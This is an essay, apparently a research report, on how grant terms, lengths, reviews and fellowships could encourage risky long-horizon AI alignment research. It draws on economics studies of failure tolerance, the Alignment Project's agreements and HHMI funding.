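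### The Alignment Project's terms

The Alignment Project, a fund from AISI and its partners, is the easiest to compare with Manso's model because it has published its terms in unusual detail. Its first round drew more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The projects range from economic theory to the mathematics of how AI systems learn.

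The recommended length depends on who funds the project. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), four to six months applies only to projects that AISI funds directly, and the longer range applies to the fund in general. AISI stated no preference between immediate and long-term impact. But applicants had to pass all five selection criteria, including feasibility, so a very original proposal with an uncertain plan could be rejected before the fund's tolerance for early failure mattered.

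DSIT, the government department that AISI belongs to, reviews each grant every month under its standard funding agreement. After a review it can continue the grant, reduce it, redefine its performance measures, demand remedial work or end it. If DSIT thinks progress is unsatisfactory, it can also stop payments and ask the researcher's institution to return some or all of the money already paid. If DSIT considers a problem fixable, it must first give the institution a reasonable chance to fix it.

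Either side can also end the grant agreement without giving a reason. DSIT's general terms require three months' notice, but the Alignment Project's version shortens this to 30 working days. Researchers are therefore assured of at most about six weeks of further funding at any time, whatever funding period the agreement states.

Under the agreement, a grantee may not change the funded activities at all, while DSIT may change them or the grant amount after reasonable written notice. Moving to another university ends the grant. If a project can't be completed, a formal review may lead to a partial refund unless the researcher has valid reasons.

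Some of these terms are ordinary protection for public money, and DSIT may rarely use its strongest powers. Other partners in the fund may use less strict agreements. Still, researchers have to consider those powers when deciding what to propose. UK AISI described the agreement as typically not negotiable.

Renewal was uncertain too. When AISI announced the 60 projects, it said the next round would open in the summer. By August 2026, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* called a similar programme that year unlikely, though AISI expected to run other academic grants. Existing grantees could ask for additional funding but were not guaranteed it. Under those conditions, a researcher has little reason to give up an early paper for a later reward.

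The terms are poorly suited to the research that one of the fund's largest donors hoped to support. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million contribution, argued for "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" and for research that would matter even if today's main methods stop working. OpenAI did not change the selection process. Some projects may have agreements better suited to that aim, but such research can easily take longer than 24 months, the top of the recommended range.

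DSIT could be more tolerant of early failure without rewriting its agreement. The standard form leaves the performance measures and monthly deliverables blank, to be filled in for each project. A theorist could propose to test three definitions of a safe equilibrium and report which fail. If all three failed, the theorist would still have delivered what the agreement required. The grant would still be short, and DSIT could still end it with 30 working days' notice, but an honest negative result would no longer count as poor progress.

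### Idleness and drift

One objection is that a funder who can't punish failure will also pay people who do very little or drift to easier work. Manso takes idleness seriously, but late rewards only partly address it.

In the example, a researcher could idle for the first year, use the known method in the second and still expect half a unit of pay. Suppose the researcher needs c units of pay to make up for the effort of a year's work. Exploring is then worth 0.675 − 2c and idling first is worth 0.5 − c, so the researcher explores only if c is below 0.175. This means the late reward has to be nearly six times c.

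A funder can do better by varying the payment for a late success according to whether an early success or failure came before it. If both methods take the same effort and idling never succeeds, Manso's formulas give a payment of 2c for success after an early failure and about 3.9c for two successes in a row. A researcher who idled in the first year can't earn the larger payment, because it requires the new method to work twice. In a grant, this could mean an ordinary renewal for a researcher who recovers from a failure, and a longer or larger one for a researcher whose new approach succeeds and keeps working.

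Manso also finds that the threat of dismissal prevents idleness. The best contract may dismiss people more readily than would otherwise make sense if their main temptation is to idle, but it should keep them on for longer if it is to play safe. A funder therefore has to judge which temptation is more likely for each applicant. Someone who has already spent years on a hard problem for modest pay probably doesn't need the threat. A short trial before the protected term seems reasonable for a stranger with no record of independent work.

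Drift is harder to prevent because the researcher is still working. A researcher who moves to a proxy problem is in effect using the known method, which brings respectable results early. A late reward discourages this only if the funder refuses to accept the proxy result as a success. For the debate project, the initial agreement could exclude any theorem that simply assumes training reaches the safe equilibrium. Otherwise the researcher can assume this in the first year, prove the theorem in the second and collect the full reward.

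Letting researchers change projects makes it easier for them to drift from the original question, and the one-page explanation is meant to limit this. It should state which part of that question the new work leaves unanswered. If Wentworth is right about how researchers flinch from hard problems, some of these explanations will be rationalisations, but an outside specialist could at least challenge them while there is still time to change course.

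The list of failed approaches helps guard against idleness, but it is easy to pad. A reviewer can check the list by choosing one item and asking to see the work behind it.

Both checks depend on reviewers who understand the research. In Manso's model the feedback is always correct, but a busy grantmaker often won't be able to tell a promising failure from a pointless one. Outside specialists can help. Eight days of their time a year at $1,500 a day would cost $12,000, or about 6% of a year's funding at MATS's extension rates.

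In the Alignment Project, UK AISI assigns each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who helps to improve the proposal but doesn't sit on the panel that decides on it. After the award, the sponsor typically holds monthly calls with the researcher. Those calls could provide the feedback that Manso recommends if AISI kept them separate from payment decisions, as it keeps the sponsor's advice separate from the funding decision. At present, AISI may tie its monitoring to payment points, and the agreement names an AISI research lead as the grant manager. A researcher who admits on a call that an approach has failed may be telling someone with a say in the next payment.

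## What studies of scientists show about longer terms

The best evidence on failure-tolerant terms comes from biomedicine. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, has for decades funded scientists on terms close to the optimal ones in Manso's model. Economists have compared these scientists with scientists on ordinary grants. They have also run experiments on pay, surveyed professors about hypothetical grants and tracked which public grants get renewed.

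### The Howard Hughes comparison

At the time of the main study, HHMI appointed its investigators for five years. The first review was mild, and reviewers judged investigators on five papers the investigators chose. If HHMI did not renew an investigator, it phased out their funding over two years. Even an investigator who failed the first review therefore received about seven years of support.

The usual alternative was a project grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Each grant lasted about three years and paid for a particular project with deliverables set in advance. A scientist whose project failed had a poor chance of renewal.

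The five-paper rule encourages risk because a scientist loses only time on a failed paper. Suppose one scientist writes 20 solid papers, and another writes five excellent ones and 15 that nobody reads. A reviewer who looks at the average will prefer the first scientist, but a reviewer who sees only the best five will prefer the second.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. The prize winners were a demanding comparison group because they too had impressed expert judges while young. The HHMI investigators could still have been better scientists, so the economists adjusted for this in two ways.

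The first was propensity-score weighting. The economists used each scientist's record to estimate the probability of an HHMI appointment, and they gave more weight to prize winners with higher probabilities. In one common version of the method, a comparison scientist with probability p gets a weight of p/(1 − p), so someone with a 50% chance of appointment gets a weight of 1 and someone with a 10% chance gets a weight of 1/9.

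The second adjustment, called difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Suppose the appointees go from two highly cited papers in the years before appointment to five in the years after, while the weighted prize winners go from two to three over the same period. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or two papers. This removes any advantage that the appointees already had and would have kept at the same level.

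After these adjustments, HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the same author's least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of inquiry.

### What else could explain the gap

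HHMI's reviewers were trying to pick scientists who were about to do outstanding work, and they may have known things that no publication record shows, such as an unpublished result or an unusually good plan. Weighting can't correct for such information because the economists didn't have it. Comparing changes over time doesn't help either if HHMI was good at spotting people whose work was about to improve.

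The main evidence against this explanation is that the HHMI investigators wrote more flops, when scientists who were simply getting better should write fewer. But they also wrote more papers of every kind. Suppose a comparison scientist writes 100 papers, including five top-1% hits and ten flops. The HHMI investigator then writes 139, with about 9.8 hits and 13.5 flops. That is 7.1 hits and 9.7 flops per 100 papers, so each paper was about 41% more likely to be a hit and no more likely to flop. If the investigators had been taking bigger gambles on each paper, we would expect the flop rate to rise too. The steady rate fits riskier work only if something else, such as better selection or more money, was lowering it at the same time.

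HHMI's awards were larger as well as longer, and the extra money could account for much of the 39%, because a bigger laboratory can run more experiments and write more papers. It could also account for some of the hits, if it paid for better equipment or larger studies. It is less likely to explain the change of direction, because a scientist with more money can just as easily do more of the same work.

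Status could raise the number of hits without any change in the research, because other scientists may read and cite a paper because its author is an HHMI investigator. The same attention would also bring citations to the weakest papers, which would tend to reduce the number of flops. Citation counts may therefore hide some failures.

Good students and postdocs also want to work for HHMI investigators. This benefits the investigators' laboratories, but part of the gain is a loss to the laboratories where those trainees would otherwise have worked. A funder that gave the same terms to a whole field could not expect every group in it to attract better trainees.

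The study can't separate these influences or show which of HHMI's terms mattered most. Myers and Tham (2023) make the same point about it in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, noting that HHMI's grants differ from the NIH's in several ways at once. The 96% is best read as the combined effect of the terms, the money, the prestige and whatever selection the weighting missed. A funder that copies only the five-year term should expect a considerably smaller effect.

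HHMI has since lengthened its term from five years to seven, on the grounds that stable support lets researchers take more risk.

### An experiment with lemonade stands

A laboratory experiment can change one term of a contract at a time. Ederer and Manso (2013) recruited 379 people at Harvard Business School for *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* and had them run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, players chose a location, a price, a colour and the amounts of lemon and sugar, from about six million possible combinations. They began with a letter from the previous manager, which described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district and said that the manager had never tried another location. The best strategy was in the school district, but players who moved there had to change at least two other settings to match the old manager's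 results.

Players could therefore exploit the known strategy by adjusting it slightly, or explore other places and probably lose money at first. The economists paid one group a fixed wage, another half of all their profits, and a third half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. The third scheme was a simple way to tolerate early failure and reward later success. Two more groups had the same late reward but were told that the game would end after ten rounds if their profits were too low. One of these groups would receive a payment if that happened, like an executive's golden parachute.

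| Terms | Players who ended in the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of profits from the last ten rounds | 80% |
| The same, with possible dismissal and a payment if dismissed | 65% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| The same late reward, with possible dismissal and no payment | 45% |
| Half of profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |

The first three groups had only about 50 players each, so the 40-point gap between late pay and ordinary performance pay is imprecise. A standard calculation gives a range of roughly 20 to 60 points, which is still a large effect. Ederer and Manso got a similar result in a second experiment, a game about prospecting for gold in which they controlled what players believed about the odds. They also tested whether players had explored only because the unusual contract hinted that exploring was a good idea, and the effect remained.

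The fixed-wage group had nothing to fear from failure but still did worse than the group with a late reward. They explored a lot, but less carefully. Only 55% kept proper track of their choices and profits in the table provided, compared with 82% of the late-reward group.

The threat of dismissal did more harm in the laboratory than in the two-year example based on Manso's model, where a late reward was enough to make exploring the better choice. Late pay combined with possible dismissal did barely better than ordinary performance pay. Risk aversion, which the example left out, may be part of the reason. Ederer and Manso found that under ordinary performance pay, more risk-averse players were less likely to find the best strategy.

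The payment on dismissal recovered 20 of the 35 points lost to the threat. This is the most direct evidence for a phase-down, and it suggests that a funder who must keep the right to stop a grant early can repair more than half of the harm by paying people for some time afterwards.

These were one-hour games in which people earned $24 on average, and the experimenters designed them to reward exploring. The experiment shows how people respond to pay when a better method exists and they can find it in 20 tries, but it can't show whether a given research field has such a method. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two other institutions registered a repeat of the lemonade experiment, scheduled to run from March 2025 to April 2026 (AEA RCT Registry, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*). It covers the three basic pay schemes but leaves out dismissal,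 so the evidence on golden parachutes will still come from the original groups.

### Whether ordinary renewals punish risk

Longer terms matter less if ordinary funders already forgive failure. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, tested whether the NIH does, using 103,164 funding cycles of the R01, its standard research grant, between 1980 and 2015. When a cycle ends, a scientist can compete for another, and a panel of experts scores the application.

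There is no agreed way to measure risk in science, so the economists used four measures. One was whether the papers from a grant included extreme successes or failures. Another was disruptiveness, which is higher when a paper overturns earlier work than when it builds on that work. The other two were how far the scientist had moved from their own previous research and how much they differed from others in the field. The economists controlled for the characteristics of the scientist, the grant and the institution, and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth. The renewal rates below are approximate and are calculated from the absolute and relative gaps the economists reported.

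| Measure of risk | Renewal rate, safest tenth | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme successes or failures | 46% | 37% | 9.5 |
| Disruptiveness | 45% | 34% | 11.1 |
| Moving away from one's own earlier work | 45% | 38% | 6.9 |
| Standing apart from the field | 42% | 38% | 4.0 |

A gap of nine or ten points adds up over a career. On the first measure, a scientist who always took the same level of risk would have about a 10% chance of winning three renewals in a row if they were in the safest tenth, and about 5% if they were in the riskiest tenth.

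The penalty was larger for inexperienced investigators and in newer areas of research. But novelty itself was associated with higher renewal rates. Panels seem willing to fund new topics as long as the work is dependable.

The panels may still have been right. All four measures depend on how the research turned out, and a panel that refuses to renew a failed project may be doing its job. Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the penalty is too large. First, it is steepest for novel work, where exploration is most likely to yield valuable results. Second, among the grants that panels renewed, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often. They argue that if panels had held all grants to the same standard, the risky grants that met it should have done about as well as the safe ones.

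The second argument is weaker than it looks. Risky projects vary more in quality, so those that pass any fixed bar will tend to include more outstanding ones and have a higher average, even if the bar was fair. A better test would be to compare projects that only just won renewal. However, the data include only scientists who had already won a first grant. They leave out scientists whose risky proposals were refused, and any who never proposed a risky idea because they expected panels to dislike it. The economists therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound.

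Some evidence suggests that scientists do hold back. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. The changes included pursuing more ambitious programmes and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to work. The respondents did not have to act on their answers, but the answers are consistent with the renewal data.

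### Length without security

HHMI combined a long term with a mild review, a phase-down and a lot of money. Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effect of length. Between October 2022 and March 2023, they surveyed professors at about 150 large American research universities and asked each one to imagine receiving a grant. The amount varied at random from $100,000 to $2 million and the length from two to ten years. The 4,175 professors in the final sample then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make. The five choices were to take on riskier projects, work faster, move to less familiar topics, enlarge current projects or improve accuracy.

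Doubling a grant's length cut the share of professors who chose to work faster by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. Length made no clear difference to risk across the whole sample. The economists then used a machine-learning method to look for groups that responded differently, and found a notable difference by tenure. When a grant was made about 2.7 times as long (one log point), the effect on choosing riskier projects was roughly ten points greater for tenured professors than for untenured ones.

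The ten points is the difference between the two groups, so it overstates the effect on tenured professors. About 59% of the sample had tenure and the average effect was close to one point, which implies that tenured professors became about five points more likely to choose riskier projects and untenured ones about five points less likely. Doubling a grant corresponds to a rise of roughly four points for tenured professors and a fall of roughly three for untenured ones. These estimates are rough, and the true figure for untenured professors may be zero. The survey therefore supports the claim that longer grants raise risk-taking only among people with tenure, and even for them the effect is small.

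Myers and Tham suggest that a slightly longer grant does not change when untenured professors are evaluated. An assistant professor who comes up for tenure in three years needs papers by then, whether the grant runs for three years or six.

The effects were also small partly because the survey varied length and amount separately, so a longer grant on average spread the same total over more years. A ten-year grant of $500,000 pays $50,000 a year, which may not cover one assistant. Real funders usually add money when they add time. Among actual grants at these universities, an extra year came with about $500,000 more. But if the survey's averages hold, tripling both the length and the amount would raise the share choosing riskier projects only from 53% to about 56%. Smaller yearly budgets therefore explain some of the weak result, but probably not most of it.

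The survey's hypothetical money also came without a competition or a review of the results. Respondents may have assumed they would later need ordinary grants again, from panels like those Azoulay and Greenblatt studied. The survey had no equivalent of HHMI's mild review and five-paper rule, which change what happens at the end of the term.

In the survey, larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing work and, though the evidence for this is weaker, less likely to move in new directions. This tentatively suggests that HHMI's bigger budgets were not what led its investigators to explore new topics.

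In a second exercise, Myers and Tham asked how much grant money professors would give up for a longer term. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year, and they valued a 1% larger grant nearly four times as much as a 1% longer one. Since 2015, an NIH programme has offered this trade in practice, with funding about 30% longer and 10–20% smaller than usual. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others worried about having to lay people off. Myers and Tham estimate that moving a researcher from a standard grant to one of these would change their choice of strategy by only about one percentage point.

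The economists conclude that a grant's design probably has more effect by changing who applies than by changing the people who receive it. In both their model and their survey, extra time appeals most to researchers who need little equipment, find it hard to raise money elsewhere, plan further ahead and dislike risk. A funder who lengthens grants to encourage bold work may therefore attract more cautious applicants.

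Only about 3% of the people invited completed the survey. The economists checked that respondents resembled the wider population in funding and publications, and corrected for differences in willingness to answer. Respondents were also describing what they thought they would do with an imaginary windfall, which may differ from what they would do with a real one.

### Security without a late reward

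Tenure is the strongest protected term in science, because a tenured professor can usually fail for decades without losing the job. Unlike HHMI's terms, tenure has no regular review at which late success earns another term. In records of more than 12,000 American faculty in 15 disciplines, publication rates tend to rise steeply in the years before tenure and peak just before the decision. After that, they usually stay high in fields with laboratories, such as biology and chemistry, and fall substantially in fields without them, such as mathematics and sociology.

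Faculty also do more novel and risky work once they have tenure, as the theory predicts. But this work yields fewer highly cited papers, whereas HHMI's investigators nearly doubled their output of such papers.

The lemonade experiment suggests one reason. Players on a fixed wage, like tenured professors, had no fear of dismissal and no reward for what they found, and they explored less systematically than players with a late reward. HHMI's investigators still had to show five good papers every few years. On this reading, security gets people to try new things, and a later test of success gets them to follow up the ones that work.

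There are other possible reasons. Professors are older after tenure and often have more administrative work. The records also have no comparison group of similar people who kept working without tenure or the prospect of it. Novel work may also take longer to collect citations. The difference between fields might have to do with money, because a biologist with tenure still has to win grants to keep a laboratory open, while a mathematician can carry on with almost none. If so, mathematics shows what happens when the deadline really disappears, and a funder of mathematical research should expect fewer papers from people on long terms. A count of papers can't show whether the remaining ones are better.

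### Funders have careers too

In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang (2014) studied venture capital investors, who decide whether to keep funding a company. They looked at companies that had raised venture capital and later sold shares to the public. They measured each investor's tolerance for failure by how long it kept funding struggling companies before writing them off. They then counted the patents held by the investor's successful companies and assessed the patents' impact.

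Companies whose investors were more tolerant of failure were significantly more innovative, and tolerance mattered most for ventures with a high risk of failure. Tian and Wang tested whether tolerant investors had simply chosen more inventive companies, and concluded that this did not explain the result. *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the link was much stronger when the investor had come in early, and that it lasted for years after the company went public, by which time the investors had usually sold their shares. Tian and Wang think early investors influence a young company's culture.

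The measure doesn't separate patience from slowness to admit a mistake, since either could lead an investor to keep funding a doomed company. The sample also contains only companies that did well enough to go public, so it can't show how much money tolerant investors lost on the rest. A funder would need to know those losses, as well as the gains, to decide whether tolerance is worth its cost.

Tian and Wang also found that some investors were less tolerant than others because they were short of capital or worried about their own careers. Both problems affected inexperienced firms more than established ones. A new venture firm has to show good results before it can raise its next fund, so it can't easily wait for a struggling company to recover.

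Grantmakers can face similar pressure. Someone in their first year at a foundation who is responsible for tens of millions of dollars may want visible successes before their performance review. A funder that promises to be patient with researchers for three years but judges its own staff every twelve months gives those staff a reason to prefer low-risk projects. Writing the promise into the grant agreement protects researchers who already have a grant, but not those whom grantmakers pass over because their projects seem too risky.

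### What carries over to alignment research

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety research is that the threat of losing one's income discourages exploration, while a late reward and a payment on dismissal both encourage it. It comes from a randomised experiment, and how people respond to pay has little to do with the subject they study. The size of the effect is much less likely to apply, because running a lemonade stand for an hour is very different from doing mathematics for three years.

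HHMI's results are harder to apply to alignment research because they come from scientists with excellent records in a field with established methods, who knew what a good experiment looked like. Some alignment researchers have similar backgrounds, including established mathematicians and computer scientists who have moved into the field, but most people finishing a ten-week training programme don't. The NIH data suggest that newcomers suffer most from impatient funders, so they might gain the most from longer terms. However, no study here shows that they would use the time as well as HHMI's investigators did.

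Citations are a doubtful measure of success even in biology, and they are worse in alignment. Suppose a theorist proves that training AI systems by debate can't reach a safe equilibrium under realistic conditions. If the proof persuades developers to drop the method, it could be one of the most useful results in the field, yet few people cite work on an abandoned approach. A paper that introduces a convenient benchmark may get thousands of citations because every new model needs a score. An alignment funder that copied HHMI's review and ranked the five papers by citations would reward work on popular problems, which longer terms were supposed to make unnecessary. The five-paper rule can still work if reviewers read the papers and accept a proof that a method fails as one of the five.

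The same problem affects what we can learn from the studies. The 96% increase is in the number of papers that other biologists cited heavily. If a long term in alignment leads people to work on neglected questions, their citations could fall even as their work becomes more valuable. This might partly explain the fall in impact after tenure, but we can't tell from citations alone.

In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants did not make untenured professors bolder. Few alignment researchers have tenure, but this result may be too pessimistic for those who work independently. Their main deadline is usually the end of the grant, which a longer grant postpones, whereas an assistant professor's is the tenure decision, which the length of a grant doesn't affect. The result applies better to alignment researchers with fixed-term university posts, whose contracts may end before a long grant does.

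Even an independent researcher with three years of funding and no prospect of a fourth may spend most of the last year producing papers for the next employer. A fourth year would postpone this, while phasing out the funding gradually or offering a job that continues after the grant would make it less necessary. The survey and the lemonade experiment both suggest that this kind of security is worth paying for alongside a longer term, and may be worth more than extra time without it.

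These studies also don't cover grants as short as many in alignment, which last a year or less even though the debate theorem needed about three years. The HHMI comparison was between terms of five years and about three, and the shortest hypothetical grant in Myers and Tham's study lasted two. The studies could understate the benefit of longer terms if the first year or two of extra time matters most because it makes slow projects possible. A biologist with three years of funding can already attempt a two-year experiment, but an alignment researcher with a 12-month grant can't.

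## Funding a researcher for several years

A multi-year fellowship supports a person instead of a single project, so someone whose first idea fails can try another without losing their income. The Howard Hughes investigators did well with similar funding, but they already had laboratories and strong records. Most safety researchers who win fellowships are younger, and many have another deadline that the fellowship doesn't postpone.

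### Career stage

The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, one of the field's first multi-year awards, funded doctoral students in machine learning. It offered up to five years of support with a chance of renewal, including tuition and a $40,000 annual stipend (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). The expected cost of 40 fellows was about $8.6 million, according to announcements from Good Ventures for the first class and Open Philanthropy for the later ones.

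| Class | Fellows | Expected cost | Average per fellow | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1.1 million | $162,000 | Good Ventures |
| 2019 | 8 | $2.3 million | $291,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | 10 | $2.3 million | $230,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2021 | 4 | $1.0 million | $250,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2022 | 11 | $1.8 million | $167,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The average for 2022 would not cover five years of the stipend, even without tuition. Students already partway through a doctorate could apply, so many fellows in that class probably had less than five years of support.

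The fellowship was also open to students who had other funding. Strong American departments usually support their doctoral students for about five years, so the award probably gave many fellows more independence rather than more time. A student on an adviser's grant generally works on whatever the grant is for, while a fellow can choose a problem the adviser has no money for. Open Philanthropy looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI, but these criteria did not particularly favour slow or risky projects. It accepted 4 of 397 applicants in 2021, and people who can win a competition like that tend to have other offers. The 2022 class seems to have been the last.

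The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, offers similar terms through its *Technical PhD Fellowships*, named after Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The fellowships pay tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, plus $40,000 a year and a $10,000 fund for expenses such as travel and computing. The institute lists 15 doctoral fellows: eight in the 2022 class, three in the next, and two in each of the following two.

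Postdoctoral researchers need multi-year funding more than PhD students do, because their contracts often last only a year or two and they have no thesis committee to help them finish. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* pay $80,000 a year, but the institute names only four recipients.

The largest of these schemes, the AI2050 fellowships, mainly funds professors. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy started the fellowships in 2022 through Schmidt Futures. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation they set up in 2024, now runs them. It named 28 fellows in 2025, and 26 of them were professors or about to become professors (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Most of the early-career fellows were assistant professors, and three years of AI2050 money doesn't usually change the date of their tenure decision.

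Steven Byrnes, a physicist in Boston, was doing AI safety research in the spare time left by work and children when a donor offered a grant in 2021 to do it full time for a year. The Astera Institute, a California foundation, began supporting the work in August 2022, and Byrnes was still a research fellow there in August 2026. Independent researchers like Byrnes probably gain the most from a longer award.

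But the schemes with the most places have funded doctoral students and professors. They are easier to fund because a university already employs or enrols them and can administer the money. Students also cost less and have the most time to use what they discover. In the example based on Manso's model, a new method is worth trying over ten years if it has at least a one in eleven chance of being sound, compared with one in three over two years. That argument holds only if the student stays in the field and can expect funding after the doctorate.

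### Length

A fellowship usually ends with a job search, and many universities advertise in the autumn for posts that begin the following autumn. A fellow whose funding ends in August therefore has to start preparing applications about a year earlier. Many people get no suitable offer the first time, so a cautious fellow would start about two years before the funding ends. A fellow who only needs another grant can wait until about five months before the end.

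| What the researcher needs next | Months before the search begins: two-year award | Three-year award | Five-year award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another grant | 19 | 31 | 55 |
| A university post, with one round of applications | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| A university post, with time for a second round | 0 | 12 | 36 |

The five-year award is only two-thirds longer than the three-year one, but it gives a researcher twice as much time before a single round of university applications and three times as much before the first of two rounds. The two-year column applies to the longest residencies that MATS began offering in 2026. A resident who wanted two attempts at getting a university post would have to start looking on arrival.

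The project to prove a theorem about debate needed 24 months, plus perhaps six for delay. A three-year award is long enough if the theorist will go on to another grant, but if they want a university post, the award should last at least 42 months.

On a fixed budget, longer awards support fewer fellows. At $188,000 a year, the cost of extensions at MATS, $2.82 million funds 15 years of work, either five people for three years or three people for five. If everyone starts looking for a job one year before their award ends, which allows one round of university applications, the three long awards provide 12 years of work before the searches begin and the five short ones provide 10. If everyone starts two years before the end to allow for two rounds, the long awards provide nine years and the short ones provide five.

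On the same budget, though, five-year fellowships produce as many successes on average as three-year ones only if each fellow is about 1.7 times as likely to succeed. That is plausible for a 30-month project, which a three-year fellow would have to interrupt to look for work, but much less plausible for a 15-month one. A funder who isn't confident of choosing well also has a reason to spread the money among more people.

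Schmidt Sciences has moved towards longer awards. It promised 25 fellows up to $12 million over two years (Schmidt Sciences, 2024), and by 2025 the term was three years. *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026) reports that the newest cohort has 28 fellows, who will share up to $16 million. The average maximum per fellow has risen from $480,000 to about $570,000, but the yearly amount has fallen from $240,000 to about $190,000. These averages combine early-career and senior awards. Schmidt Futures put the early-career award in 2024 at up to $300,000 over two years, and senior fellows evidently got much more.

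A theorist who works alone would probably welcome a longer grant that pays less per year, but a professor who has to pay three doctoral students might not.

### Whether the money follows the researcher

A funder can pay a university or institute to employ the researcher, or it can let the researcher take the money elsewhere. The Buterin postdoctoral award requires a host. According to a Harvard notice for its researchers, titled *Future of Life Institute*, an applicant must find a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to support their AI safety research.

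The written commitment makes it harder for a professor to accept a fellow and then assign them other work. It also rules out people who can't find a willing professor, who may include those with the most unusual ideas. And it doesn't help a fellow whose mentor later moves or loses interest.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, went further and employed its fellows itself. Its *Research Scholars Programme* gave early-career researchers a salaried two-year contract, help with visas and an office shared with several related organisations. It took nine of about 150 applicants in its first round and ten of about 250 in its second. Scholars had to live in Britain and normally had to work from the office about three days a week.

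An employer of this kind provides colleagues and takes care of much that an independent researcher has to arrange alone, but the colleagues may not share the researcher's specialism. *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (Hadshar, 2020) includes comments from about 11 of the first 19 scholars. One of the few philosophers felt academically isolated and wanted more senior people to give guidance in philosophy. A scholar with a different specialism sometimes felt the same, and expected the problem to be common among people who came to study one narrow area in depth. Most theorists with a long-horizon project work in that way.

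Byrnes works for Astera, which is in California, but he lives in Boston and is not affiliated with a university. He works mostly independently and discusses drafts online with a coworker and other researchers. This arrangement suits someone who already knows what to work on and has people who will criticise the work, but a recent PhD graduate may lack both.

A funder can get many of the benefits of a host without making the researcher dependent on it. The funder could give the award to a university that employs the researcher, on condition that any unspent money moves with the researcher to any new host that accepts the same terms. Under the Alignment Project's standard agreement, moving to another university ends the grant. That may not matter much for a one-year project, but over five years a supervisor could easily change jobs.

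### What the researcher may change

Applicants to the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme described two projects they might pursue, but they didn't have to work on either after joining. Scholars decided how to spend most of their time. The institute offered each scholar meetings with an adviser every two weeks, optional six-week projects under a supervisor, and quarterly reviews by an advisory board that the scholar chose. In the second year, scholars spent three to six months on a major project that was supposed to produce something useful.

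Many of the scholars Hadshar quoted liked the freedom best, but several also found it difficult. One had expected the work to resemble writing a master's thesis in mathematics, for which a supervisor had suggested the theorem and anyone competent could check the proof. At Oxford the scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often couldn't tell whether the work was going at a reasonable pace or needed a new approach. Another reported giving fewer talks and attending fewer conferences than in a previous job, because the programme gave little incentive to deal with people outside the institute.

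In Manso's model, an explorer who gets no feedback after the first year does worse than someone who never explores. The mathematician's account suggests how this might happen in practice. The programme had advisers and reviews, so scheduling meetings may not be enough. Someone there has to know the subject well enough to say that an approach isn't working. A scholar who picks their own board may also pick people who are too kind to say so.

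The programme was also designed more to help scholars find a research direction than to support long work on one. It advised people who already had a clear long-term plan that they might do better to start on it immediately, for example in a doctorate. Its standard projects lasted six weeks or, at most, six months. Two years of salary gave scholars time to explore, but there is little sign that the programme expected them to spend those years on one hard problem.

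Byrnes thinks that somebody will eventually build AI that learns in roughly the way the human brain does, and he wants to know how to give such a system good motives. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), his review of the year, describes a milestone he reached at the end of 2024. After years of work, he published a theory of how the brain might produce compassion and a desire to follow norms. He then decided that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns and turned to using what he knew to design safe AI.

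Byrnes's alignment work went much more slowly than his neuroscience work, and he compares it to wading through waist-deep mud. In neuroscience, he had plenty of experiments to draw on, and the puzzles were surrounded by things he already understood. He had neither advantage when trying to align a kind of AI that nobody has built. A researcher whose funding was up for renewal in twelve months would have had a strong reason to stay with neuroscience, where results came more easily. Byrnes moved to the harder problem and was still working on it at the end of 2025, when he judged that both of his main ideas had severe flaws.

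This is the clearest case among these awards of a researcher using long support as funders hope. Byrnes spent more than two years at Astera before he concentrated on the problem that mattered most to him. That order was deliberate, since the plan from the start of the 2021 grant was to study the brain and then apply the lessons to AI safety, though Wentworth might see some flinching in it. In 2025 Byrnes also publicly abandoned at least one line of work, on what happens if several powerful AI systems exist at once.

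The agreement should fix only the research question and let the fellow change the method. The Future of Life Institute does something close to this with its definition of AI existential safety research, which includes many kinds of theory and experiment but doesn't automatically include work that only makes AI more capable. A fellow whose first approach fails can try another within those limits. But the definition is broad enough that a fellow could drift from a hard problem to an easy one and still meet it, so a long award also needs a short statement of the question the fellow set out to answer.

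### The last year

A fellow who has spent three years on a hard problem may have little to show an employer. If fellows spend their last year writing quick papers to avoid this, the funder gets only about two years of the research it wanted.

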